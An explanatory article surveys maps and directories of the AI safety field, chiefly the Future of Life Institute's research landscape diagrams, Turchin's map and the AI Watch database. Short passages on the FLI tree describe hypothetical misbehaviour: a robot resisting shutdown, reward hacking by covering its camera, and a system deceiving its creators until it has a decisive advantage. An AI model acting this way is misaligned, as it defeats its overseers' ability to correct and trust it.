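# Maps and directories of the AI safety field

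## What maps and directories of AI safety show

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious unintended harm. Much of it is technical research. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a brief from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, defines this research as work to identify, prevent and mitigate unintended behavior in AI systems. The rest is governance (laws, standards and company rules), advocacy, teaching and funding. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field grew from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to roughly 1,100 in 2025, about 600 of them technical.

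The AI safety field has about 1,100 people and no central source of information. Its courses, funders, discussion groups and research programs mostly run their own websites. Since the mid-2010s, people in the field have tried to bring this information together in two kinds of overview. A field map is a diagram of a field's topics, organizations or people. A directory is a searchable list with descriptions and links, with or without a map. An entry is a single item in either one, such as an organization, a funder or a research topic.

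Newcomers have the clearest need for an overview. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI*, a forum post by someone who had spent 6 to 12 months learning about the subject, opens by saying that many newcomers find the field hard to navigate. It also points out that the two best-known routes, technical research and governance, have become very competitive. GovAI, a governance research institute, reported 1,300 applicants for its 2026 winter fellowship. A beginner may therefore also want a map to find less competitive work.

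Several people who already run projects find it a pain to keep track of funders and their application windows, according to *New AI safety funding newsletter*. They told this to AISafety.com, a site with many volunteers that collects resources for the field. Manifund's digest, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, also covers who gives money in the field, for applicants, prospective donors and people who want a job in grantmaking.

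Working researchers want an overview too, because they cannot read everything. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly survey by Arb Research, is meant to help readers track down a half-remembered paper, learn the existing criticisms of an approach, and find someone to ask. According to MIT's site on AI risk, officials and company managers struggle to compare possible responses or see where action is most needed, because research on the risks is scattered across papers, technical reports and overlapping frameworks.

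### Topics, and the people who work on them

A field map can show either what there is to work on or who is working on it. Makers often call both kinds "a map of AI safety".

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Research Landscape* is a map of technical research topics, each with a definition and a discussion. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, built it from existing research agendas and papers. Its *Value Alignment Research Landscape* also covers ethics and governance. Readers can use diagrams like these to learn how one problem bears on another, but not to find out where to apply for a job.

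Several maps cover organizations, people and programs. Turchin's *The map of x-risk-preventing organizations, people and internet resources* plots those working to prevent existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival, including AI. *aisafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem* announced a map for AI safety alone, and *Interactive AI Governance Map* (McDoodles, 2024) later presented one for AI governance.

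Readers cannot simply convert a map of organizations into a map of topics, or the reverse, because an organization can drop a topic but keep its name, staff and place on the map, and work on a topic can move between organizations and continue after some of them close. Some maps therefore use an intermediate unit, the research agenda, which is a line of work that shares methods, aims or people across several papers and often several organizations. The methodology page of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes a "messy many-to-many relation" between agendas and the papers and organizations they span.

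### Four decisions behind any map

Anyone who maps a field has to decide what counts as one entry, which candidates to include, where each entry goes on the page, and who keeps the map up to date. An invented example shows how much depends on each decision. Mira, a volunteer in the fictional town of Port Ellery, has made a map of AI safety there with six entries.

| Entry | What it is | Region on Mira's map |
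|---|---|---|
| Ellery Lab | University group that studies the inner workings of AI models | Research |
| Dr. Okafor | Independent researcher on the same subject | Research |
| Northgate Institute | Think tank with forty staff, one of whom writes about AI law | Research |
| Harbor Fund | Gives grants to safety projects | Money |
| Safety Basics | Eight-week course, taught by Ellery Lab | Learning |
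| Tuesday Group | Reading group that meets in a café | Learning |

Mira first decided what counts as one entry. She could have listed the Safety Basics course under Ellery Lab, which teaches it, but she gave it its own entry because beginners can join the course but not the lab. If she had counted only organizations and groups, she would have left out the course and Dr. Okafor, leaving four entries. If she had mapped research topics, the lab and Okafor would have shared one entry because they study the same thing, and the Harbor Fund would have had none.

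Then she needed an inclusion rule, which is the test a candidate must pass to become an entry, whether the mapmaker states it or just applies it. Mira's stated rule is to include anyone in town who publicly claims to work on reducing harm from AI. Northgate qualifies because of one employee out of forty, so a rule that required most of the staff to work on this would exclude it. A local software company that tests its models for dangerous behavior but never mentions this in public doesn't qualify, though it may well do more for safety than the café group does. Being listed doesn't indicate quality, because Mira doesn't assess how well people do the work they claim to do.

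Even a careful compiler of a map or directory can only include organizations they have heard of, so the result is narrower than their stated criteria. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts the relevant organizations its author could find. When a reader named some others, the author replied that he had never come across them in his search and would work on adding them.

Layout is how the maker places the entries, whether or not they follow a rule. Mira paints three patches of color for research, money and learning, and puts each entry in the patch that suits it. Within a patch, she writes the name wherever there is room, so its exact position has no meaning. A visitor could easily conclude that the Harbor Fund pays for Ellery Lab because the two are just across a border from each other, but the fund doesn't pay for the lab and is there only because its name fit in the gap.

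Mira also has to keep her map up to date. She plans to check all six entries every January. If the Tuesday Group stops meeting in March, beginners who use her map will keep going to a café where the group no longer meets for the next ten months. If she let other people comment on her list, a former member might report the closure within the week. She would still have to choose between deleting the group and moving it to a graveyard, a part of the map for projects known to have ended. In *Bryce Robertson's Shortform*, Robertson says that lists of courses, funders and local groups are useful but generally go out of date. He helps run AISafety.com and has had to clean up outdated information himself.

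These choices also constrain one another. Courses and grant rounds have closing dates, so a maker who lists each one has far more to check than one who lists only institutions. A generous inclusion rule also adds checking and fills up the page.

### Kinds of layout

Makers of field maps have arranged entries in at least six ways, including Mira's colored patches. A radial tree shows a hierarchy as branches spreading from a center, with broad subjects near the middle and narrow ones at the tips. It can also have cross-links, which are lines joining entries on different branches. A map with illustrated regions looks like a drawn landscape in which each category has its own territory. Robertson (2025) announced one with 16 areas, including advocacy, forecasting and funding, in *Map of AI Safety v2*. A chart with axes positions entries by stated variables. *A genealogy of AI safety* uses three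 axes, for era, type of actor and direction of work, and joins them with colored ribbons.

A flow diagram links one kind of work to the next with lines or arrows, showing how separate efforts connect. A geographic map places entries by location, which suits local groups. Robertson announced a map that covers more than 100 in-person AI safety communities.

Finally, in a computed map, an algorithm positions items using the texts or citations of papers. ETO's *Documentation* describes one such map, which covers nearly 92,000 clusters of publications from all the sciences. Clusters sit closer together when more citations link them and their titles and abstracts are more similar. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI* applied the general idea to papers and forum posts on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

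Distance has a stated meaning on the geographic map and on ETO's map, but neighbors on an illustrated map may be unrelated.

### The list beneath the map

Most of these maps are built on a table. Each row gives an entry's name, a short description, a link and a category, and the map adds a position and perhaps a picture. The entries on aisafety.world come from a public spreadsheet, as *aisafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem* explains, so readers report mistakes on the map by commenting on the spreadsheet. The newer map at AISafety.com shows the same data below it as searchable cards, according to *Map of AI Safety v2*. The Future of Life Institute's safety diagram also exists as an academic paper with the same content.

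One database can supply several products. AISafety.com's *Funding* page lists every funder in its database, with whether each is accepting applications and any closing date. The site uses the same database for a newsletter, planned for about twice a month, that includes only new opportunities and those about to close. Either would be hard to draw as a landscape, because dates change too often and readers looking for funding want to sort by deadline.

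A list also handles entries that belong in several categories better than a drawing does, because one row can name all the categories, while a drawing has to put the entry in one spot or repeat it. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, for example, arranges its agendas in a tree but allows a person or a piece of work to appear under more than one branch.

Some directories have no drawing. AI Watch, by Issa Rice, consists of tables of people, organizations and the positions that connect them. Its code repository dates to October 2017, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

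Maps mostly help readers who don't yet know what to look for. A beginner who has never met the term "interpretability" (the study of what goes on inside a model) won't type it into a search box, but she can see it on a map alongside neighboring topics and click on it. A list is better for someone who already has a name in mind.

However, the drawing can suggest things that aren't in the table. Mira's spreadsheet has no column for how close the Harbor Fund is to Ellery Lab, but her map shows a distance between them, and visitors will assume the distance means something.

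The main maps and directories of the field are these, with the latest sign of life from each where there is one.

| Map or directory | Maker | Year | Kind of entry | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research landscape | Future of Life Institute | Late 2010s; no date on the page | Research topic | Online in September 2026 |
| Value alignment landscape | Future of Life Institute | Late 2010s; no date on the page | Research topic, including ethics and governance | Online in September 2026 |
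| Map of organizations against existential risk | Turchin | 2015 or later | Organization, person, website | PDF linked from a forum post |
| AI Watch | Rice | 2017 | Person, organization, position, agenda | Site dated June 16, 2024; code changed in January 2026 |
| aisafety.world | McDoodles | 2023 | Organization, person, resource | New version at AISafety.com since April 2025 |
| Map at AISafety.com | Robertson and volunteers | 2025 | Organization, program, project | Listings dated March 2026 |
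| *Funding* | AISafety.com | No launch date given | Funder, grant program | Listings dated March 19, 2026 |
| AI Safety Funder Bulletin | Manifund | 2026 | Funder | Text dated November 1, 2026 |
| *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* | Arb Research | Yearly since 2023 | Research agenda | Third edition, covering work up to November 2025 |
| *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI* | Jan Kirchner and colleagues | 2022 | Paper or forum post | Published analysis |

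## The Future of Life Institute's diagrams of safety research

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held Beneficial AI 2017, a conference for AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers on how to make AI turn out well. Richard Mallah, who worked at the institute and helped organize the conference, wrote a guide to the technical research for it. The guide, the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), has about 40 pages of text, and its subtitle describes it as input for brainstorming. Mallah last edited it, as version 0.41, on January 2, the day before registration opened, according to the schedule in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017).

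"Beneficence" means doing good as well as avoiding harm, since a harmless machine may still be useless. Mallah treats safety, robustness and beneficence as closely related, and notes that people sometimes call all three "AI safety" for short. He wants people to build systems that do what is good, not just what is powerful.

He borrowed heavily from four documents. Two are research agendas from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. One agenda covers the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason and decide, and the other covers machine learning. The third document is a review of concrete safety problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and the fourth is the Future of Life Institute's earlier paper on research priorities.

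Mallah also credits fifteen people with feedback, fourteen of whom are named in the caption to the conference's group photograph. Some worked at AI companies, such as Paul Christiano at OpenAI and Vika Krakovna at DeepMind, and others at universities, such as Vincent Conitzer at Duke and Bart Selman at Cornell. Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre helped organize the conference. Nate Soares and Andrew Critch were at MIRI, which had supplied much of the map's material. On January 7 Mallah joined Soares, Amodei, Krakovna and two others on a panel about the technical research agenda.

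### Five branches

The opening page shows the whole field as a radial tree with five main branches. The example of a hypothetical household robot, instructed to leave no visible dust, illustrates how the branches differ.

- Foundations covers open problems in mathematics and philosophy that matter to several parts of safety at once. What would it even mean for a robot with limited time and knowledge to decide well?
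- Verification is about proving that a system satisfies its formal specification. Engineers might prove that the robot always keeps cleaning until its camera detects no dust.
- Validation is about whether a system that meets its specification still behaves badly. Mallah's version of the question is "Did I build (or ask for) the right system?" The robot could meet its specification by covering its own camera.
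- Security applies the methods of computer security to problems specific to AI. A prankster might fool the camera with a printed pattern.
- Control covers ways for operators to keep control of an advanced system, such as being able to stop the robot halfway through the job.

The wording for Security and Control follows the short definitions that Forbes (2018) reprinted from the institute's later map, which kept all five branches.

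The branches differ enormously in size. The table of contents lists 223 topics below them, counting every heading at every level.

| Branch | Topics | Levels below the branch | One of its topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 26 | 4 | Decision Theory |
| Verification | 11 | 2 | Automated Vulnerability Finding |
| Validation | 137 | 5 | Safe Exploration |
| Security | 19 | 3 | Penetration Testing |
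| Control | 30 | 4 | Monitoring |

Validation has 61 percent of the topics. One of its six parts, Increasing Contextual Awareness, has 52 topics counting itself, more than Foundations and Security combined. It covers giving a machine a richer and more accurate picture of the world, including a sense of when it doesn't know something.

Mallah defines the validation branch very broadly, to include whether an agent understands its environment and its own actions, and whether it acts robustly in line with its operators' wishes. That covers most of what anyone might want from a safe machine, so the branch being twelve times the size of verification doesn't mean that validation is twelve times as important or had twelve times as many researchers.

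Mallah also divides some subjects much more finely than others, so the number of topics mostly reflects how often he decided to add a heading. Adaptive control theory, a whole field of engineering that designs systems whose parameters vary or are unknown at the start, is a single topic under Verification with no subtopics. Reward Capping, under Validation, is also a single topic, but it covers only the idea of limiting how much reward a system can collect so that it won't pursue large but very unlikely rewards. Mallah explains it in two sentences.

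### From a branch to a leaf

One line in the hierarchy runs outward from Validation to a topic it contains, Averting Instrumental Incentives. An instrumental incentive is a pressure to acquire time, power or resources because they help with almost any goal. Mallah cites arguments that capable systems will have such incentives by default. The dusting robot, for example, might resist being switched off because it couldn't dust while off.

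The topic below that is Domesticity, the idea of rewarding an agent for having little effect on its surroundings. This requires a way to quantify how much the agent changes the world, so the next topic is Impact Measures. Impact Regularizers follows. A regularizer is a term that designers add to a system's objective to discourage some kind of solution, and here it penalizes the agent for recognizably changing the world.

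The line ends at Defined Impact Regularizer, where the designer chooses the measure of impact in advance. One version penalizes any change to the environment. Another compares the outcome to a baseline, such as the starting state or the result of a known safe policy. The designer has to know enough about what the agent will encounter to pick a sensible baseline. Learned Impact Regularizer is next to it on the tree. In this approach, the agent uses its experience across several tasks in similar environments to learn which side effects to expect.

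The lines along this path represent different relationships. A defined regularizer is a kind of impact regularizer, an impact measure is a tool for achieving domesticity, and domesticity is one proposed answer to instrumental incentives. All three are drawn the same way, so a reader has to open the text to find out which one a line represents.

The text also contains objections that the diagram's labels don't show. Penalize Influence, another entry under Domesticity, would penalize an agent for being able to cause side effects, whether or not it causes any. Mallah passes on a warning that a system that loses reward for gathering control might learn to appease its creators and deceive them until it had a decisive advantage.

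### Lines between the branches

In the interactive version, a reader can drag the tree and zoom in. Hovering over a topic shows its definition, and clicking on it opens the discussion. The orange lines are cross-links, and hovering over one shows how the two topics are related. The Future of Life Institute recommends a larger screen because of the amount of content, and warns that the page isn't ideal for mobile devices because it relies so much on hovering.

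In the paper, the same relations appear as sentences that begin "See section". Many include a reason, and since the paper and the web page share their content, hovering over an orange line presumably shows these reasons.

One topic in Foundations, Logical Uncertainty, covers uncertainty about what follows from things a person already knows, whereas most uncertainty is about facts a person hasn't observed, such as whether it is raining in Lima. Someone may know all the rules of arithmetic and still be unsure whether a certain forty-digit number is prime, because nobody has done the calculation. Any real machine will constantly be in this position because its computing time is limited. Mallah thinks researchers have given the subject much less attention than it deserves, and he refers readers to six other topics.

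| Linked topic | Branch | What it is about | Reason for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Induction | Validation | Assigning confidence to logical claims before proving them | Puts the theory to work in agents |
| Open Source Game Theory | Foundations | Agents that can read each other's source code | Makes use of logical uncertainty |
| World-Embedded Solomonoff Induction | Validation | Prediction by an agent that is itself part of the world it predicts | Would find progress useful |
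| Resource-Aware Reasoning | Validation | Thinking with limited time and memory | Would use the results |
| Game Theoretic Framing | Validation | Putting moral notions into the form of games between agents | Realistic models need it |
| Grounded Ethical Evolution | Validation | Letting norms develop among agents under incentives | Makes simulations more realistic |

Five of the six are on a different branch, so a reader who looked only at Foundations would think of logical uncertainty as a puzzle for logicians and miss that Mallah expected work on machine ethics to depend on it.

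Four of the six topics refer back to Logical Uncertainty. Logical Induction and World-Embedded Solomonoff Induction don't, although both cover closely related problems. Bounded Rationality, another topic in Foundations, refers to Logical Uncertainty, which doesn't refer back to it. So someone who reads the paper one entry at a time can miss a connection, depending on which entry they start from. The orange lines show connections better because each line is visible from both topics.

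Some of the most useful cross-links are prerequisites. Mallah calls avoiding reward hacking a crucial prerequisite to goal stability, and goal stability a prerequisite for corrigibility. Reward hacking is when a system games its own measure of success, as the robot does when it covers its camera. Goal stability means that the system's objectives don't drift as it learns or modifies itself, and corrigibility means that it lets people correct it. These topics are on three different branches (Validation, Foundations and Control), so the tree alone doesn't show that one has to come before another. A student deciding what to learn first would get more from this chain than from the hierarchy.

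Other links are too broad to help. Theory of Counterfactuals, which is about how an agent should reason about actions it doesn't take, lists ten "relevant sections" without explaining why any of them is relevant. They include all of Verification, all of Security, both halves of Control and the four largest parts of Validation, which together contain more than 190 of the 223 topics. Nearly everything in AI safety may well touch on counterfactuals, but a list this broad gives readers little guidance.

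### One method in two places

A tree gives each topic one parent, and some research doesn't have one. Mallah's clearest example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a formula called the reward function determines how much it gets. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead watches a person act and tries to infer the reward function that the person seems to be following. Mallah notes that this method assumes people are roughly pursuing a particular objective, when they are often irrational or ill-informed.

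The cooperative version treats the person and the machine as partners in a game. Both try to get the best result as judged by the person's values, but only the person knows what those values are. The machine therefore has a reason to watch and learn before it does anything drastic. For example, if its owner keeps stepping around a pile of papers on the floor, the machine can infer that the papers should stay there. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, traces the technique to a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which it calls influential.

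Mallah lists the method twice on his tree. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" is under Validation, at the end of a branch that runs through Value Alignment, Robust Human Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learner" is under Control, on a branch that runs through Oversight and Scalable Oversight. Mallah explains in a cross-reference that the first is about learning a person's values up front, and the second uses the same algorithm for control while the system is running. He also points to the method from two other topics under Validation, one on agents that learn values together and one on using several agents to avoid side effects.

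That is a reasonable distinction, but it shows that he grouped this work by its use. If he had grouped it by method, the algorithm would have had one entry with two applications. Nothing about the algorithm determines which grouping is right, but under his, someone browsing Control may take the learner for a separate invention, and anyone counting topics will count it twice. Methods for predicting how a human would judge a situation are also listed twice, under Validation as Scaling Judgement Learning and under Control as Human Judgement Learner.

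Duplicates like these are probably better than single entries. If Mallah had listed the method only once, he would have hidden one of its uses, and a reader interested in oversight might never have found the method. But when a tree needs many duplicates and cross-links, its hierarchy shows less of how the topics are related than it appears to.

### How comprehensive it was

Mallah writes that the document is meant to be "a comprehensive map and reference set for the field." He also warns that the field is young, that most of the listed techniques are still exploratory, and that there are likely many topics nobody knows of yet. The map can therefore be comprehensive only in covering what people had already written about.

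By that standard he did very well. The citations in the text run to number 489, which is a lot for a conference handout. One reason to include so much was that experts had argued the field should keep a portfolio of approaches for the time being, since teams were working under very different assumptions. Mallah therefore covers ideas that rarely appear together, from software testing to the safety of emulated human brains, and doesn't rank them.

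Still, the map's coverage follows its sources. All 15 topics below Avoiding Reward Hacking cite Amodei and colleagues, MIRI's machine learning agenda, or both, so this part of the tree is close to a merged outline of two papers. If neither paper had raised a particular way for a system to game its reward, the map would probably have left it out.

The tree is also out of date. None of its 223 headings mentions language models, the technology behind later chatbots. Mallah couldn't have been expected to predict this in January 2017, and his own caveat covers the omission. The tree still gives newcomers a good picture of what safety researchers were discussing in 2016, but it isn't "comprehensive" today.

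The text is about as unfinished as its version number suggests. In the section on verifying intelligent systems, a long list of proposed principles follows a stray colon with no introductory sentence. The same list appears again a few lines later with the sentence included.

No outside reviewer seems to have checked the map. In *Updates on FLI's Value Aligment Map*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether anyone external had reviewed it for completeness and accuracy. A volunteer who had worked with Mallah said no, and could remember only the feedback he got while writing. Charlie Steiner, a forum user who was new to the map, found it complete in the way an encyclopedia entry is and called it "one person's really good shot at making a map of value alignment," but said it didn't really cover research in progress. This was a quick impression, and Steiner wasn't sure a full review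 was worth doing, but it fits the document. Mallah lists problems and techniques with references, but the tree doesn't show who is working on them now.

### Adding ethics and governance

The conference covered more than Mallah's tree, which has no branch for weapons policy or employment because it maps technical research. In her slides, Krakovna (2017) presented work by the institute's grantees, including Heather Roff's on meaningful human control of autonomous weapons and Moshe Vardi's on a summit about job automation. She then pointed the audience to the research landscape and added that much more remained to be done.

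The institute's second diagram, the Value Alignment Research Landscape, fills that gap. Lucas Perry, who had a background in philosophy and worked at the institute, made it with Jessica Cussins and Mallah. In the institute's 2018 podcast episode *AI and the Value Alignment Problem with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry*, he described it as a really big tree, almost like an evolutionary one. He divided the subject into three parts: technical safety, ethics and governance. Forbes listed seven branches, which matches Perry's division if the technical part is counted as Mallah's original five.

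The ethics branch covers questions such as whether moral facts exist (metaethics), what people ought to do (normative ethics), and how people form moral judgments (moral psychology). Governance covers law, policy and coordination between countries. Perry particularly wanted it to address a winner-take-all race, in which developers cut corners on safety to be first.

Ethics already appeared on the first tree, where Mallah had put a Theory of Ethics in Foundations, with topics such as how to combine the preferences of many people, and a large group of Ethics Mechanisms in Validation. There it was either theory to support engineering or a component to build into a machine. On the second map it became a main branch. Governance had no comparable place on the first tree.

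The term "value alignment" changed meaning between the two diagrams. On Mallah's tree, Value Alignment is one of six parts of Validation, with 34 topics including itself. On the second map, it names the entire subject, including the five technical branches. Anyone comparing the diagrams or reading papers from those years has to check which sense is meant.

Perry had argued for the wider sense at a workshop that the institute held in Long Beach in December 2017. Perry (2017) wrote in *The Ethics of Value Alignment Workshop* that even if researchers solved every technical problem within a few years, people would still have to settle whose values a machine should follow and who gets to decide. The institute gives a similar reason on the map itself, saying that besides solving intelligence, people have to work out what it is for and the political setting in which this happens.

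Perry also hoped that technical researchers and ethicists would use the map to learn each other's concepts. He thought that technical researchers probably knew little metaethics, and that ethicists spent little time on how inverse reinforcement learning works. Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist who co-founded the institute, remembered a roboticist at the workshop telling the ethicists that he just wanted them to say what to implement in his system. The ethicists wanted the engineers to explain what ethical issues they were actually facing.

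Inverse reinforcement learning is an example of where a shared map might help. The first tree presents it as a technique with some known statistical problems. In the podcast, Chita-Tegmark asked whether people can convey the right information about their preferences, or even have access to those preferences. Perry said that the method also depends on open questions in law and in the theory of value. He wanted researchers in every field to identify problems like this, which they can't solve without answers from another field, and then divide up the work.

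The second map doesn't show how to divide effort among technical work, ethics and governance. Perry said it was an open question how much time and money each should get, and how much of ethics people need to solve at all. He didn't recommend an even split, though the diagram might suggest one by giving the three parts equal rank.

### Dates and revisions

The page for the second map is undated, but the map was public by February 28, 2018, when the podcast episode that gave its address came out. The program of the Long Beach workshop lists Perry as introducing "the conceptual landscape" on the morning of December 10, 2017. That was very likely this map or a draft of it, since he used the same phrase for it in the episode. In notes to another episode, an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill, the Future of Life Institute called the map "a preliminary landscape".

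Mallah tried to produce the fuller version that the word "preliminary" suggests. According to the volunteer on LessWrong, Mallah wanted the next version to be a "Body of Knowledge" for AI safety, covering both advanced general AI and methods for making existing machine learning systems safer. Contributors from universities and companies would supply the content through a new Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety.

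The project got as far as design documents for the interactive features. The volunteer who had offered to build the interface in 2020 admitted to badly overestimating their web development skills and their ability to work through a lockdown. They stopped in April 2021 without publishing a prototype. The consortium wound down for unrelated reasons.

Neither diagram appears to have a revised edition. The second extended the first, but the institute left the original in place, and the 2017 paper is still at version 0.41. The LessWrong reader spent about half an hour looking for an update to the value alignment map and found only a document last edited in January 2017, which is Mallah's paper for the earlier tree.

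The pages for both diagrams still warn readers about known issues in Internet Explorer, which Microsoft retired in 2022. In an earlier survey of research directions, to which Mallah had contributed, the Future of Life Institute said it would try to publish future versions that kept up with progress in the field. But 223 interlinked discussions with hundreds of references are hard to keep current, and a change to one topic may affect the cross-references in a dozen others. Mallah had written most of the text.

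## Two early inventories of people and organizations

At around the same time, two other people compiled the names of those doing the work, which Mallah's tree leaves out. Alexey Turchin, an independent writer on existential risk, released his map as a PDF, and Issa Rice built AI Watch as a database. Readers who found an error in the PDF had to wait for Turchin to issue a new version. Contributors to AI Watch can correct a single row, although this helped less than one might expect.

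### Turchin's map

Turchin knew of three earlier attempts. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group, had compiled a directory in 2012 and 2013, but many of its links no longer worked. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), posted a list in 2014. In 2015, Andrew Critch made the map that Turchin considered the most beautiful and useful. Turchin complained that it left out organizations that also want to prevent existential risks but disagree about what those risks are. Turchin's post is undated, but it can't be earlier than Critch's map.

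Turchin tried to include every active organization that shares the aim of preventing global risks, whatever its worldview. He also counted some individuals as organizations if they had an important blog or field of research. He briefly described each organization, based partly on its public statements and partly on his own opinion of its work. Readers' comments suggest that he grouped organizations by the risks they work on and gave Reddit forums their own box.

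Compiling the map led Turchin to think that small organizations concentrate on working with large ones, mainly MIRI and FHI, and tend to ignore each other. One explanation he gave was social signaling, presumably meaning that a small group gains standing from a prestigious partner but not from another small group. His other explanation was that large organizations are better at making contacts.

Turchin also noticed that several organizations had similar goals. Each small organization seemed to want to be the only one presenting solutions to global problems, with the full attention of the UN and governments. He expected this to produce noise, rivalry and possibly incompatible solutions, especially in AI safety. He proposed a shared forum for brainstorming, a journal to review the best ideas, and a wiki to collect the results.

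This is plausible, but his evidence for it is weak. He used only public sources and admits that he can't provide information on "the underlying net of relations". Two small groups that talked privately every week would have looked the same to him as two groups that ignored each other. He also thought that AI safety had the most cooperation of any area and that outsiders couldn't see most of it, which is a good reason to doubt how much an outsider could tell about rivalry there.

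Readers found more ordinary problems. Someone from the Global Priorities Project pointed out that it had already merged into the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes doing good as effectively as possible. Another reader objected that the Foundational Research Institute focuses on risks of astronomical suffering, not on existential risks in general. The two are related but not the same. Most of the other comments corrected names, nine in all, including "Tobi Ord" for Toby Ord and "Karl Shulman" for Carl Shulman. Turchin promised to update the map immediately.

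The misspellings are minor, though a reader who searched the PDF for "Carl Shulman" wouldn't have found him. The merger is a bigger problem for a map of active organizations. If Turchin deleted the Global Priorities Project, readers of the new version wouldn't learn that it had existed, and anyone with an old copy would still think it was independent.

### One row per position

Rice began developing AI Watch on October 23, 2017, according to AI Watch's *About*. Vipul Naik, who runs a website that tracks donations, funded it by paying for individual tasks and giving Rice a stipend. Rice wrote all the code, and he, Naik and two others supplied data. Rice wanted the site partly because there was no single place to look for people in the field.

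Each position has its own row, usually with a title, dates and links to the evidence. These are the rows for Encultured AI, a startup that Critch co-founded.

| Person | Title | Start | End | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Critch | CEO and co-founder | December 2021 | Blank | Part-time |
| Andrew Critch | CEO | March 2022 | Blank | Full-time |
| Nick Hay | CTO and co-founder | Blank | Blank | Blank |

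Here a reader can see that Critch went from part-time to full-time after three months, and can look up his positions at five other organizations, including MIRI. A map like Turchin's would show only his name.

The positions listed on the site also show some of the network that Turchin couldn't see. Nine people, including Nick Bostrom, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, have held positions at both MIRI and FHI. This doesn't prove that the two institutes cooperated, since people may have held the positions years apart. Anyone can check this overlap on the site and look up any other pair of organizations the same way. The site lists 199 people with positions at two or more organizations, led by Christiano with ten, and a picture with a line for every connection would be unreadable.

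AI Watch's data is harder to use for questions about change over time. Its tables count 9,061 positions, probably including many outside AI safety, because a sister site uses the same database. The number of positions starting each year rises from 174 in 2010 to 931 in 2021, then falls to 534 in 2023. The fall is more likely to mean that contributors hadn't yet entered many of the recent jobs than that hiring had slowed sharply, because *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field was growing.

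A blank end date can also mean either that someone still has the job or that nobody has found out when they left. Of the 9,061 positions, 6,172 have no end date, so the table can't reliably show who works at an organization today, which is probably what visitors most often want to know.

Contributors to AI Watch get their data from places like team pages, LinkedIn, blog posts and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Their instructions include several checks for mistakes. One finds people with the same surname at the same organization, in case "Alex Ray" and "Alexander Ray" are one person. Another finds anyone with two positions at one organization and no end date for either, like Critch in the table above. A third finds organizations with positions newer than their last recorded major update.

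These checks miss some errors. The site lists nine people at both OpenAI and Anthropic, another AI company, but there should be at least ten. Chris Olah worked at both, but the site treats him as two people because he is "Christopher Olah" at OpenAI and "Chris Olah" at Anthropic. The surname check can't find this because it only compares names within an organization. The site also has separate entries for "University of Oxford" and "Oxford University".

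### Who gets in

Rice had no firm inclusion rule and relied on what he called his best guesses. For people, he looked for public work on AI safety that was new, or at least an original summary. The work could be a paper, a book, a flowchart, a Facebook post or a substantive comment on someone else's blog. Repeating standard arguments didn't count. He also noticed whose names kept coming up in discussions and on workshop lists.

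For organizations, he looked for a stated interest in AI safety, preferably with some output. He also had to decide which of their staff to include. He added office managers at safety organizations, though he wouldn't have added people doing the same job elsewhere, and he wasn't sure this was ideal. At companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, he tried to add only the safety staff, but added everyone if he couldn't identify them.

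That last choice had a large effect on the totals. OpenAI has the longest list on the site, with 363 people, nearly twice as many as MIRI's 185. OpenAI's list includes Reid Hoffman, an investor who sat on its board, and Google DeepMind's list of 91 includes John Jumper, who is known for predicting the shapes of proteins. These totals would badly mislead a reader who used them to compare how much safety work each organization does.

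Rice left out funders because he hoped Naik's donations site would cover them. Some are still listed for other roles, including Jaan Tallinn, one of the field's major donors, who appears under four organizations.

These rules are quite informal, but so are those for similar projects. *aisafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem* gives only one standard for the later map, a "reasonably comprehensive list" of organizations, people and resources. In June 2018, Rice extended his database beyond AI safety with a sister site, Org Watch. In *About*, his introduction to that site, he calls its criteria "completely arbitrary".

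He worried that a couple of blog posts was a fairly low bar for including someone, and that he might not be able to keep up or the list might "feel diluted". He hadn't seen this happen yet, and thought proper tagging could reduce the problem by letting visitors filter out people they didn't care about. But contributors did very little tagging. Of the 9,061 positions, 8,928 aren't tagged with a subject such as policy or technical research, so visitors can't usefully filter by subject.

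Rice also worried about "lost purposes". The site might track the wrong thing, or AI safety itself might lose its purpose, and the site would then lose its purpose too. He said he hadn't thought much about this and was "pretty mindlessly just adding things" in the meantime. The first problem has partly happened with OpenAI, where a longer list mostly reflects the growth of a technology company.

In *AI Watch*, Rice warns visitors not to read a listing as praise. He calls it "mostly a sociological indication" that a position or organization is associated with the AI safety community and claims to work on the problem. He had some plans to add assessments of whether the work makes AI safer but hadn't added any, whereas Turchin's map included his opinions from the start.

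### Asking to be removed

A person may have good reasons not to want their past jobs listed on AI Watch. Under its loose removal policy, Rice and Naik honor a request if the person has a reasonable justification and the information isn't easy to find elsewhere, for example on an employer's website or LinkedIn. One such justification is starting a career in mental health and not wanting future clients to look up their personal details. Information that is easy to find elsewhere can still qualify if the person is already getting it removed there. Requests go to Naik. The policy isn't binding, and he and Rice may refuse a request or change the rules without notice.

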